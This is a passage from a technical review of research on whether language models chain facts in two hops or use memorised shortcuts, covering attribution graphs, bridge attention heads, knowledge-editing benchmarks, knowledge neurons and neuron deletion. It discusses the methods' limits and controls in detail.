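It's hard to see how a model could have memorised a link from Dallas to Constantinople, so it must have combined the inserted empire with the request for a capital. This is good evidence that Claude has a working second hop that takes its input from the Texas features.

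The swaps are less informative about how much the second hop normally contributes. The researchers made the inserted features stronger than usual and set the Texas features to minus two times their normal activity. This negative setting could push the model away from "Austin" and also cancel support from the direct path. Setting the Texas features to zero would better test what the direct path can do by itself.

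The direct path from Dallas to Austin may not be a memorised shortcut in the strict sense. Dallas and Austin are both large cities in Texas and often appear together, so the Dallas features might promote "Austin" whatever the question is. In that case, the direct path would be an example of adding up independent contributions. Asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, where the answer is Houston, would help distinguish the two. If the Dallas features promoted "Austin" just as strongly for this question, the link would not depend on the request for a capital.

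The substitute could also make an indirect path look direct. One feature can contribute to many later feed-forward blocks, so a Dallas feature might supply something the original model computes only after identifying Texas. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related case in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. This exchange is visible when each layer has its own substitute, but not when features can write across layers.

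### Errors, missing attention and selected prompts

The error terms have no interpretation, and the graph doesn't show what caused them, so part of either route could pass through them. Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps with two scores that would both be 1 if features accounted for everything. One example graph, made with 10 million features, scored 0.80 on the measure that gives credit for partial explanations and 0.61 on the one that rewards complete explanations. On a smaller 18-layer model, a substitute without error terms or fixed attention gave the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest prompts.

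Even with the error terms, the substitute can respond differently from the original model when researchers make the same change to both. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. A chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin spans several layers, so the tests on Claude itself are more persuasive than the graph.

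Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the last token attended to "Dallas", although it includes the information that attention carried from there to the end of the prompt. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and add this to the graphs.

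Lindsey and colleagues say they selected their examples. They obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes as proof that a mechanism exists in some cases. The Dallas example therefore doesn't show how often Claude uses two steps. If graphs are easier to understand when a model takes clear steps, the published examples may also make chaining look more common than it is.

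Later studies of open models have tested more prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own feed-forward neurons instead of a trained substitute. For the Texas question, the researchers sorted the important neurons into six groups, then changed their activity to test their effects. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and labelling on the same questions and again found a route through the state. The two-step route is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's trained features or of labelling by hand.

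*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label graphs for 100 questions asking for a capital in Gemma-2-2B, with both trained features and raw neurons. Automation makes it practical to study every question in a set instead of only the clearest ones. But the bridge entity in these questions is always a state or country, and models seem to chain facts unusually well through countries. Similar studies of questions about the birth years of films' directors would therefore be more informative about composed questions in general.

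### Attention heads that carry the bridge entity

If the model finds Texas at the token "Dallas", attention has to carry something from there to the last token. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the attention heads that do this in two large open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept only the questions for which the model could recall each fact separately but could not give the answer when they removed the first entity or the first relation. In English, Llama answered 3,538 of the remaining 10,059 questions correctly (35%).

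They scored each head by how much it mattered for three kinds of question:

$$\text{score} = z(I_{\text{first hop}}) + z(I_{\text{two hops}}) - z(I_{\text{second hop}})$$

where $I$ is the head's estimated importance and $z$ puts the three on a common scale. A head should score highly if the model needs it when it has to work out the bridge entity, but not when the question names the bridge entity. After further filtering, they had 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that mattered in every language, out of 5,120 in each model.

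The researchers then replaced the output of these heads with their average output over many questions. This reduced the probability of the right answer by an average factor of about 2.3 to 8, depending on the model and language. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers reduced it by no more than about 5%.

Strengthening the heads could also fix failures. Kim and colleagues doubled the heads' output on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This fixed an average of 45% of failures in Llama and 25% in Qwen, with a maximum of 52% for Llama in Japanese. In these cases, the model had the facts but didn't use them enough. Doubling random heads fixed 10% of failures in Llama and 5% in Qwen. Some failures are evidently so close to success that almost any disturbance can fix them, which is another reason to compare back-patching with a random intervention.

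The evidence that these heads carry the bridge entity is less direct. The ranking depends mostly on the two-hop term, which alone gives nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.96), so a head could score highly because it helps with some other part of a two-hop question. Kim and colleagues also used Patchscopes only on separate groups of heads that were specific to one language, not on the heads that mattered in every language. They accepted a head if the bridge entity appeared in a single trial.

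*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a similar division of labour from interventions on individual heads in 100 cases. Heads that mainly restored the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly restored the final answer, which is consistent with chaining. But many heads restored both, which makes it harder to assign each head to one hop.

### Measuring routes that support the same answer

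Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths in almost every prompt they examined. When two paths lead to the same answer, removing one at a time may not show how much each contributes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 5 points through Texas and 3 directly from Dallas, while its only rival, "Houston", gets 1. Converting scores to probabilities with softmax gives:

| Routes left in place | Score of "Austin" | Probability of "Austin" |
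|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 99.9% |
| Through Texas only | 5 | 98% |
| Direct only | 3 | 88% |
| Neither | 0 | 27% |

Removing either the Texas route or the direct route alone leaves the answer unchanged, even though both contribute a lot. A researcher who removed only one of them could conclude that the model didn't need it. Only the last row shows that the answer depends on the two together.

Arora and colleagues' results include a case of partial dependence. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they set a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. The probability of "Austin" fell by a little under half, but its odds fell from about 28 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, so the group looks moderately important on the probability scale and crucial on the odds scale. The remaining support for "Austin" could come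 from a direct link or from neurons for Texas in other groups.

Removing neurons that promote the first word of a capital instead made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. It still reached the bridge entity, but not the capital. If a direct link from Dallas were strong enough to produce "Austin" without these neurons, the model should still have given that answer. This suggests that the direct link is weak in Llama or relies on the same neurons.

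When researchers block one route through a model, later parts may also compensate by contributing more than they did before. The answer then survives through a backup route that played little part in the normal run, which makes the blocked route look less important than it was. Kim and colleagues used average outputs instead of zeros partly for this reason, since zeros can create hidden states unlike any the model normally has and trigger this compensation. Averages make it less likely but don't rule it out. So if the model still answers "Austin" after researchers remove Texas, that is weak evidence that it was using a memorised shortcut before the intervention.

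## Editing one fact and checking the composed answer

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, whereas activation patching changes what the model computes in a single run. After editing one fact, researchers can ask a composed question that depends on it. The answer should change if the model chains facts together, but stay the same if the model uses a stored link from the first entity to the answer.

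In the Olympic example from Ju and colleagues, the edit changes the host country of the next Games from Japan to France. A model that works out the continent from the host country now answers "Europe", because the edit leaves its knowledge that France is in Europe unchanged. If the model has instead stored a direct link between the Games and Asia, it still answers "Asia". Researchers have to check the host country first, because a model that still names Japan hasn't absorbed the edit.

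### How ROME and MEMIT change the weights

Many of these experiments use rank-one model editing (ROME), a method from Meng and colleagues. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, $W$, as the associative memory described earlier, in which a key $k$ (a pattern of neuron activity) retrieves a value $Wk$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the steps. For the Olympic edit, researchers would run the model on a sentence such as "The next Olympic Games will take place in" and record the key $k_*$ at the last token of the subject, "Games". They would then use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model say "France" when the block outputs it at that token. Finally, they would change the matrix so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$:

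$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The added matrix is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which makes it "rank-one". The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse makes the edit depend less on features that many keys share. For any key $k$, the block's new output is

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

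The fraction equals 1 for $k_*$, so the block outputs exactly $v_*$. For an unrelated key, the fraction is close to 0, so the output hardly changes. Rewording the question produces a somewhat different key, which may receive only part of the correction.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once. MEMIT calculates the change needed in the hidden state at the subject by the end of a range of layers. It then edits the feed-forward blocks in that range, from the lowest up, so that each supplies a roughly equal part of the change. In GPT-J, the usual range is layers 3 to 8, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). The blocks above layer 8 keep their old weights.

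### New facts that models can state but rarely combine

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, the benchmark that much of the later work uses. They sampled chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept those in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and changed at least one fact in each. In one chain, the creator of the film *WALL-E* worked for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The correct answer to a question about the city where the creator's employer has its headquarters therefore changes from Emeryville to Beijing. Each question comes in three wordings, and a model gets credit for answering any of them correctly.

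These are the results for GPT-J. The first row counts original answers, and the others count new ones:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Composed questions right | Composed questions right with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The gap was wider for real changes, such as a new British prime minister. ROME inserted all of these facts, but the model then answered 0.3% of the composed questions correctly, compared with 34.3% before editing.

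The unedited model failed on most composed questions although it knew all the facts, so 40.5% is a fairer target than 100%. The 7% may not show that the model used the edits successfully at all. In a later test on the same benchmark, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that an unedited GPT-J already gave the "new" answer to 7.7% of the questions. Many questions ask for a country or a language, and each is asked in three wordings, so a model has three chances to name the right one.

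Writing out the steps helped less than expected, and a stored link doesn't explain the remaining failures well. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods hard-code new facts locally and don't integrate them with the rest of the model's knowledge.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of consequences. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits and has separate tests for an edited fact used as the first hop and as the second. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. A question about the professions of Prince's siblings uses the edited fact as the first hop, while a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, uses it as the second.

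Three editing methods did poorly on most of the tests across five models, though results were better on larger models. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results. This leaves any stored link in place, so some of the editing failures probably come from how these methods write facts into the weights.

### A second copy that the edit didn't reach

These benchmarks count any wrong answer as a failure, so a low score doesn't show that the model kept giving the old answer. Ju and colleagues therefore isolated the cases where the edited model answered all the single-fact questions correctly but still gave the old composed answer. They attribute these cases, about a fifth of the failures, to shortcuts.

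Zhang, Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the model chains the two facts both before and after the edit. In their example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. When asked for the capital of Spain, the model retrieves the edited fact in its early layers, at the token "Spain", and answers "Hartford". When asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship, it must first identify Spain. In GPT-J, bridge entities were most readable at the last token in layers 15 to 17, and final answers in layers 21 to 24. By then the computation has passed the edited layers. If the model has a second copy of the fact in later layers, as discussed earlier, that copy still gives Madrid, so the model returns the old answer without using a shortcut.

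This explanation predicts that an edit should carry through when the edited fact is the first hop, because the early layers handle that hop. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested roughly 300 two-hop questions of each kind, using PMET, a refinement of MEMIT that they also applied to layers 3 to 8:

| Position of the edited fact | Original answer, before editing | New answer, after editing |
|---|---|---|
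| First hop | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Second hop | 41.7% | 2.9% |

The unedited model's scores on the two kinds were fairly close, so difficulty can't explain the contrast. On the full benchmark, which includes longer chains and several edits at once, the edits at the end of a chain had little effect. The model gave the old answer to 41.9% of these questions, compared with 44.3% before editing.

A stored link from the first entity to the answer should survive an edit to either hop, so the success of first-hop edits suggests that stored links weren't the main reason for the failures in this test. However, a first-hop edit changes the hidden state at the first entity's name, which is probably what would activate a stored link, so the edit could disable a link that previously produced the answer. Success after a first-hop edit is therefore only moderate evidence that the model was chaining the two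 hops before the edit.

### Edits in deeper layers

If the second hop uses facts stored in later layers, editing those layers should help the model give the new answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues added a second round of edits in layers 16 to 20, at the last token of a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". When the edited fact was the last in the chain and the model answered without writing out its steps, the share of new answers rose from 6.5% to 33.4% and the share of old answers fell from 41.9% to 24.3%.

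Both the depth of the edit and the prompt mattered. In a smaller test, PMET alone scored 15.9% and the full method scored 28.4%. Editing the deeper layers with a plain statement of the fact scored 17.7%, and editing the early layers with two-hop prompts scored 15.1%.

The two-hop prompts make the improvement hard to interpret. Teaching the model to answer "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Barcelona's country could update a deeper copy of Spain's capital, but it could also create a new direct link from Barcelona to Hartford. The researchers drew their prompts from Wikidata, as MQuAKE did, and don't describe removing chains that also appear in the test. On LLaMA 2 7B, prompts that the model generated itself worked nearly as well (26.9% versus 28.4%), so overlap with the test is less likely to explain the gain, although these prompts may include some of the same well-known entities.

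He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, avoided this problem by using ROME to insert only plain single facts at different depths in GPT-J. One of their questions is "Which country is the tallest building in the world in?" An edit to the first hop makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the answer becomes France. An edit to the second hop moves the Burj Khalifa from the United Arab Emirates to Spain.

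| Edited layers | Composed questions right, first hop edited | Composed questions right, second hop edited | Edited second-hop fact recalled when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 91.6% |

First-hop edits worked best in early layers and second-hop edits in late ones, as expected if the model chains the two hops. Late layers' advantage for the second hop is larger than it looks, because late edits depend heavily on the exact wording. The cosine similarity between the keys for an original prompt and a reworded one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. If $C$ were the identity matrix and all keys had the same length, a reworded prompt would receive 80% of the correction at layer 5 and 50% at layer 25. Dividing the composed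 score by the score on the reworded single fact roughly adjusts for this and gives 5% at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20.

Putting the fact into six layers raised the second-hop score to 39.8%. This looks like good evidence of chaining, because the edits should not have changed a stored link from "the tallest building in the world" to the United Arab Emirates, but it is weakened by the edits' effect on other facts. In a separate test by He and colleagues, the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects in 76.3% of cases after an edit to layer 5, but in only 17.0% after edits to all six layers. A model that outputs "Spain" for almost any building would get the composed question right without identifying the Burj Khalifa. Spillover probably isn't the whole explanation, since edits to five layers lowered that figure just as much (to 16.8%) but reached only 25.3% on the composed questions.

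*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used individual neurons to choose which layers to edit. It distinguishes value neurons, which raise the answer's score, from query neurons, which activate value neurons in later layers. If an early neuron adds the vector $v$ to the hidden state and a later neuron has the key $k$, the early neuron contributes $v \cdot k$ to activating the later one. In GPT-J, query neurons were most important one or two layers before the value neurons. Removing the top 100 query neurons from layer 16 reduced performance on two-hop questions by 46%, and removing the top 100 from layer 18 reduced it by 62%.

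Their method applies PMET to the layers with the most important neurons of each kind. They tested it on questions that the unedited models almost always answered correctly:

| Model | Best earlier method | ACE | ACE without the top two value layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 38.6% (MEMIT) | 46.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8% (ROME) | 58.2% | 34.7% |

These gains are weak evidence about latent reasoning, because the researchers used chain-of-thought prompts. They also chose the layers by running the model on the dataset's own composed questions. The exact locations are doubtful too, since the paper reports GPT-J's main value neurons in layers 28 to 30, but the model has only 28 layers.

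### Why a successful edit doesn't locate the original fact

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that models store facts there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared a layer's importance according to causal tracing with how well an edit to that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1%. ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer they tested except the last.

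Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model stores in others. Results from He and colleagues fit this suggestion. After an edit, the original answer was still among the model's top ten predictions in 46% of cases, so the edit seems to override the old fact without erasing it.

Successful edits in layer 20 therefore indicate that the second hop can use a fact placed there, but they don't establish that the model already kept a second copy of the fact in that layer. An edit strong enough to override an old fact might also override a stored link, in which case even a model that had relied on a shortcut would give the new answer.

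### Telling a stored answer from an unedited copy

A typical failure fits both explanations. Barcelona and Madrid appear together in countless texts, so a model that still answers "Madrid" could be using a stored link or an unedited copy of Spain's capital. Other combinations of edit and question would give different answers:

| Edit | Question | Answer with an unedited deeper copy | Answer with stored links for well-known pairs |
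|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic host becomes France | Continent of the host country | Europe | Asia |
| Capital of Spain becomes Hartford, early layers only | Capital of Barcelona's country | Madrid | Madrid |
| Same edit | Capital of the country of a village seldom mentioned with Madrid | Madrid | Hartford |
| Same edit, early and deeper layers | Capital of Barcelona's country | Hartford | Madrid |

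The third row assumes that a model with no stored link for the village would reason in two hops, and that the second hop would use the edited fact. The last row assumes that the deeper edit doesn't override the stored link.

Editing the Olympic host tests for shortcuts better than editing Spain's capital. The edit replaces Japan with France but doesn't change France's continent, so an unedited copy of the second fact would still lead to Europe. An answer of "Asia" may indicate a shortcut, but it could also mean that the wording of the composed question failed to activate the edit. Researchers could check this by looking for "France" and "Japan" in the hidden states while the model answers.

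Some failures fit neither explanation. After first-hop edits, GPT-J often answered with the new bridge entity itself, such as "Eiffel Tower" when the question asked for a country. When He and colleagues removed the bridge entity from the possible answers, the number of correct answers after edits to layer 5 rose from 85 to 121, the same number the unedited model got right. In these cases the model could complete the second hop, but the edit had made the bridge entity score too highly.

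Existing comparisons support different explanations. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that failures depended on which hop they edited, which favours the explanation that an unedited copy remains. Ju and colleagues found that the old answer was most persistent when it often appeared together with the first entity in text, which favours stored links. But models also know more about frequently mentioned entities, so they may be better at completing the old chain when it involves them. Ju and colleagues also grouped edits to different parts of the chain, and some of their cases could involve unedited copies.

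Neither comparison varies both the edited hop and the co-occurrence, so neither can distinguish between the two explanations. A more decisive experiment would edit only second-hop facts, such as the capital of Spain, and ask the model about equally well-known first entities that differ in how often they appear with "Madrid". If the old answer persisted equally for all of them, an unedited copy of the fact would be the more likely cause.

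## Finding and deleting memorised answers in feed-forward weights

If a stored link makes a model keep giving an old answer after an edit, deleting the link should let the model give the new one. Ju and colleagues tested this by finding feed-forward neurons that supported the answers to composed questions, setting them to zero and checking whether knowledge editing then worked better. Their study is the most direct test of memorised shortcuts in feed-forward weights, and it relies on an earlier method for finding the neurons that matter to an answer.

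### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, developed the method on BERT, an older 12-layer model from Google that fills in missing words. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank. They then took one feed-forward neuron and raised its activation from zero to its normal value, $\bar{w}$, in 20 equal steps. At each step they calculated the gradient, which is how fast the probability $P$ of the right answer changes as the activation changes. The neuron's score adds up these gradients:

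$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

If all the other neurons keep their normal values, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability would drop if this one neuron were set to zero. For example, if BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 60% normally and 48% with a certain neuron set to zero, that neuron's score is 0.12. Testing one neuron at a time can miss neurons that compensate for each other, as with the two routes to "Austin".

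Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose scores were more than a fifth of the top neuron's. Some of these might respond to grammar or particular words, so the researchers repeated the search with about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons found for most wordings. They adjusted how many wordings had to share a neuron until an average of two to five neurons remained per fact. Most of these "knowledge neurons" were in the top layers.

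Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Zeroing the most active neurons instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The researchers also rewrote the values of the fact's neurons to favour a different answer, and that answer then ranked first in 34.4% of cases. The same change to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded. So the method finds neurons that affect an answer, at least in BERT and for single facts.

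### Neurons shared by composed and single questions

Ju and colleagues reasoned that a model that chains facts should use many of the same neurons for a composed question as for the single questions that make it up. A low overlap would suggest a shortcut. Like the attribute rate ratio, this comparison is an attempt to infer from a model's internal activity how it reached its answer.

Their 3,000 questions came from MQuAKE, with 1,000 each of two, three and four hops. The first entity and the answer appeared together in Wikipedia for more than two thirds of them. Counts from Dolma, another public collection of training text, had a correlation of 0.74 with the Wikipedia counts. The counts are only a rough guide to what a model could have memorised. One of the highest, 42,754, is for "Rhode Island" and "English", and "English" can appear in a passage for many reasons besides the language people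 speak there.

For GPT-J, they measured the overlap as

$$O = \frac{|N_{\text{single}} \cap N_{\text{composed}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}$$

where $N_{\text{single}}$ contains the important neurons for the single questions and $N_{\text{composed}}$ those for the composed question. They compared pairs that appeared together more than ten times with rarer ones:

| Prompt | Ten co-occurrences or fewer | More than ten |
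|---|---|---|
| Answer given at once | 3.41% | 2.89% |
| Answer after written steps | 3.61% | 3.46% |

As the shortcut hypothesis predicts, the overlap is lower for frequent pairs and when the model answers without written steps. But the differences are at most about half a percentage point, and Ju and colleagues give no margins of error. Frequent pairs still had lower overlap when they tried stricter and looser thresholds for counting a neuron as important. The effect of written steps was less consistent, and at the loosest threshold it reversed for rare pairs, which had slightly more overlap without written steps (3.09%) than with them (3.01%).

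The formula also makes the percentages hard to interpret. Ju and colleagues found about ten times as many important neurons for the single questions as for the composed one, so the overlap could not exceed roughly 10% even if every neuron important for the composed question was also important for a single one. (They define $N_{\text{single}}$ as an intersection, but its size suggests that they used the union.) A chain with more hops has more single questions, which makes the denominator larger and the overlap smaller. If frequent pairs came from longer chains, or if their composed questions had fewer important neurons, the overlap would fall even if the model reached its answers in the same way. Ju and colleagues don't report the overlap by number of hops or describe limiting the comparison to questions that GPT-J answers correctly. Zhong and colleagues found that it answered only about 40%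 of such multi-hop questions correctly.

### Whether the neurons hold knowledge

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method used to find "knowledge neurons", whose name implies that they store facts, to grammar and got similar results. In BERT, one neuron supported "this" and "that", and another supported "these" and "those". Setting the second neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun, although no rule of English grammar ties it to one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together.

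They also found that the neurons rarely determine an answer. Setting them to zero reversed BERT's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

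This criticism barely weakens the idea of a memorised shortcut. A pattern that makes "Paris" a more likely answer whenever "Eiffel Tower" and "capital" appear would be a shortcut whether or not it counts as knowledge. Ju and colleagues similarly reply that they aren't trying to find where a model keeps its knowledge, so the neurons need only reflect how it reaches a decision. That is a fair defence of using the neurons to find out what supports an answer, but the overlap measure also assumes that a model uses the same neurons for a fact when the fact comes up in a different question.

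Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested nearly this assumption by rewording questions about single facts. For each fact, they counted the neurons found for more than one wording as a share of those found for any. In Llama 3 8B, 84% of facts fell below their cut-off for consistency, with an average share of 3%. The other 16% of facts averaged 16%, so the average for all facts was about 5%. Three methods of finding neurons agreed that 77% of facts were inconsistent, though this figure depends on the cut-off. They concluded that the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact.

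If changing a few words replaces most of the neurons, a composed question should share few neurons with the single questions even when the model answers it by chaining them. The 3% overlap in GPT-J is not far from the 5% for reworded questions in Llama 3 8B, though the models and formulas differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The overlap between reworded questions would be a natural baseline for Ju and colleagues' measure. Without a baseline, the low overlap is very weak evidence of shortcuts.

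Inconsistent neurons also make deletion difficult. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, Chen, Cao and colleagues scored the effect of deletion at 0.34 on the wording they had used to find the neurons but only 0.04 on other wordings. Deleting the neurons for every wording raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) still uses a version of the gradient method to find neurons, but argues that learned features are better units for analysing knowledge.

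### Old answers that survive an edit

Ju and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that old answers persist after knowledge editing. They edited GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a small network to turn ordinary training gradients into targeted edits. They then asked each composed question in three wordings and counted an old answer as a shortcut failure only if the model recalled each individual fact correctly.

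Depending on the model and method, between 14.6% and 24.1% of cases had such a failure on at least one wording, and between 9% and 12% had it on all three. The figure of a fifth given earlier comes from these results, which appear to be shares of all edited cases rather than of failures. A stored link to the old answer can't explain a much more common error, in which the model recalled the single facts but answered at least one wording with neither the old answer nor the new one. This happened in 39% to 58% of cases.

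The old answers could also have other explanations. A deeper copy of the fact may have survived the edit, or the new fact may be in a form that the second hop can't use. Shi reports that when facts learned by fine-tuning were written in a usable form, the model combined them with other facts more often than it did its original knowledge. Or the edit may disrupt the chain, causing the model to fall back on a common answer, such as "English", which happens to be the old one.

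Ju and colleagues' best evidence for stored links is that the average number of co-occurrences was particularly high where the model gave the old answer to all three wordings. But a few pairs with tens of thousands of co-occurrences can dominate an average. Common answers also appear together with many names, so guessing would produce the same pattern. Frequent pairs were also easier in general. With MEMIT on LLaMA 2, at least one new answer was correct in 12.6% of all cases, compared with 17.5% of those with more than ten co-occurrences. Shortcut failures were also more common in the second group, at 29.3% compared with 21.6% overall. Both differences fit the earlier suggestion that models know more about famous entities.

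### Deleting the neurons behind the old answer

For the deletion experiment, Ju and colleagues used only the pairs with more than ten co-occurrences. They found the important neurons for each of the three wordings of a composed question, took those that all three had in common and set them to zero. The table shows the share of cases with at least one correct new answer, and the share with at least one shortcut failure:

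| Model and editing method | Correct, before deletion | Correct, after deletion | Shortcut failure, before | Shortcut failure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 29.2% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 13.7% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 12.5% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 22.1% |
| LLaMA 2, MEND | 25.0% | 23.8% | 31.1% | 21.5% |
| LLaMA 2, ROME | 17.7% | 19.2% | 32.1% | 25.4% |
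| LLaMA 2, MEMIT | 17.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 22.1% |

Shortcut failures fell in all six comparisons, by a wide margin in LLaMA 2. The success rate rose in five but fell for LLaMA 2 with MEND, which had the largest drop in shortcut failures. If deletion were removing a shortcut and letting the model chain the edited facts, that comparison should have had the largest gain in success rate.

The gains are also smaller than they look, because a case counts as a success if at least one of its three wordings gets a correct answer. The share of cases with all three correct fell in five of the six comparisons. When each wording is counted separately, using Ju and colleagues' breakdown, old answers from LLaMA 2 with MEMIT fell from 23.2% to 15.9% of all responses, but correct new answers rose by less than a tenth as much, from 12.2% to 12.9%.

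A model can lose an old answer without gaining a right one in at least two ways. It may give a different wrong answer. Or the deletion may damage its memory of a single fact, and the question then no longer counts as a shortcut failure, because that category requires the model to recall each of the single facts. Ju and colleagues don't report how often the models recalled the single facts after deletion, so it's unclear how much this second effect contributed.

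The main difficulty is that the method selects any neuron that raises the probability of the old answer, whichever route the model takes. In the Olympic example, an upper-layer neuron could promote "Asia" because the hidden state contains "Olympic Games" or because an earlier layer has identified Japan. Deleting it makes "Asia" less likely in both cases. We would therefore expect fewer old answers even if the model had no stored link.

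Ju and colleagues report no control in which they delete the same number of random neurons, which would show whether any disturbance of this size helps. Dai and colleagues included a random control when they rewrote facts, as did Kim and colleagues when they strengthened attention heads. A stricter control would delete neurons found from an unrelated question with the same answer, such as one about a mountain in Asia. If that removed the old Olympic answer just as well, the neurons would be promoting the word "Asia" rather than linking it to the Games.

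Another useful test would be to delete the neurons before any edit and ask the original composed question. A model with both a shortcut and a working chain should still answer "Asia", since the chain gives the same answer. Ju and colleagues don't report this test. They present deletion as a way to reduce the risk and support their hypothesis, but not as a complete remedy, because nobody could find and delete the neurons for every composed fact. They think preventing shortcuts would require changes to how models learn from their original training text.

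### Removing the weaker parts of a weight matrix

Other researchers have removed much larger parts of the feed-forward weights without first choosing an answer to delete. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which works on one weight matrix at a time. Any matrix $W$ is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction $v_i$ and writes another, $u_i$, with a strength $\sigma_i$. LASER keeps only the $r$ strongest:

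$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \hat{W} = \sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For each model and task, Sharma and colleagues searched for the matrix and the value of $r$ that gave the best accuracy on a fifth of the questions, then tested that choice on the rest. Some of their results were:

| Test | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after | LLaMA 2 7B, before | LLaMA 2 7B, after |
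|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Single facts (Wikidata) | 51.8% | 65.9% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Reasoning about what people believe | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

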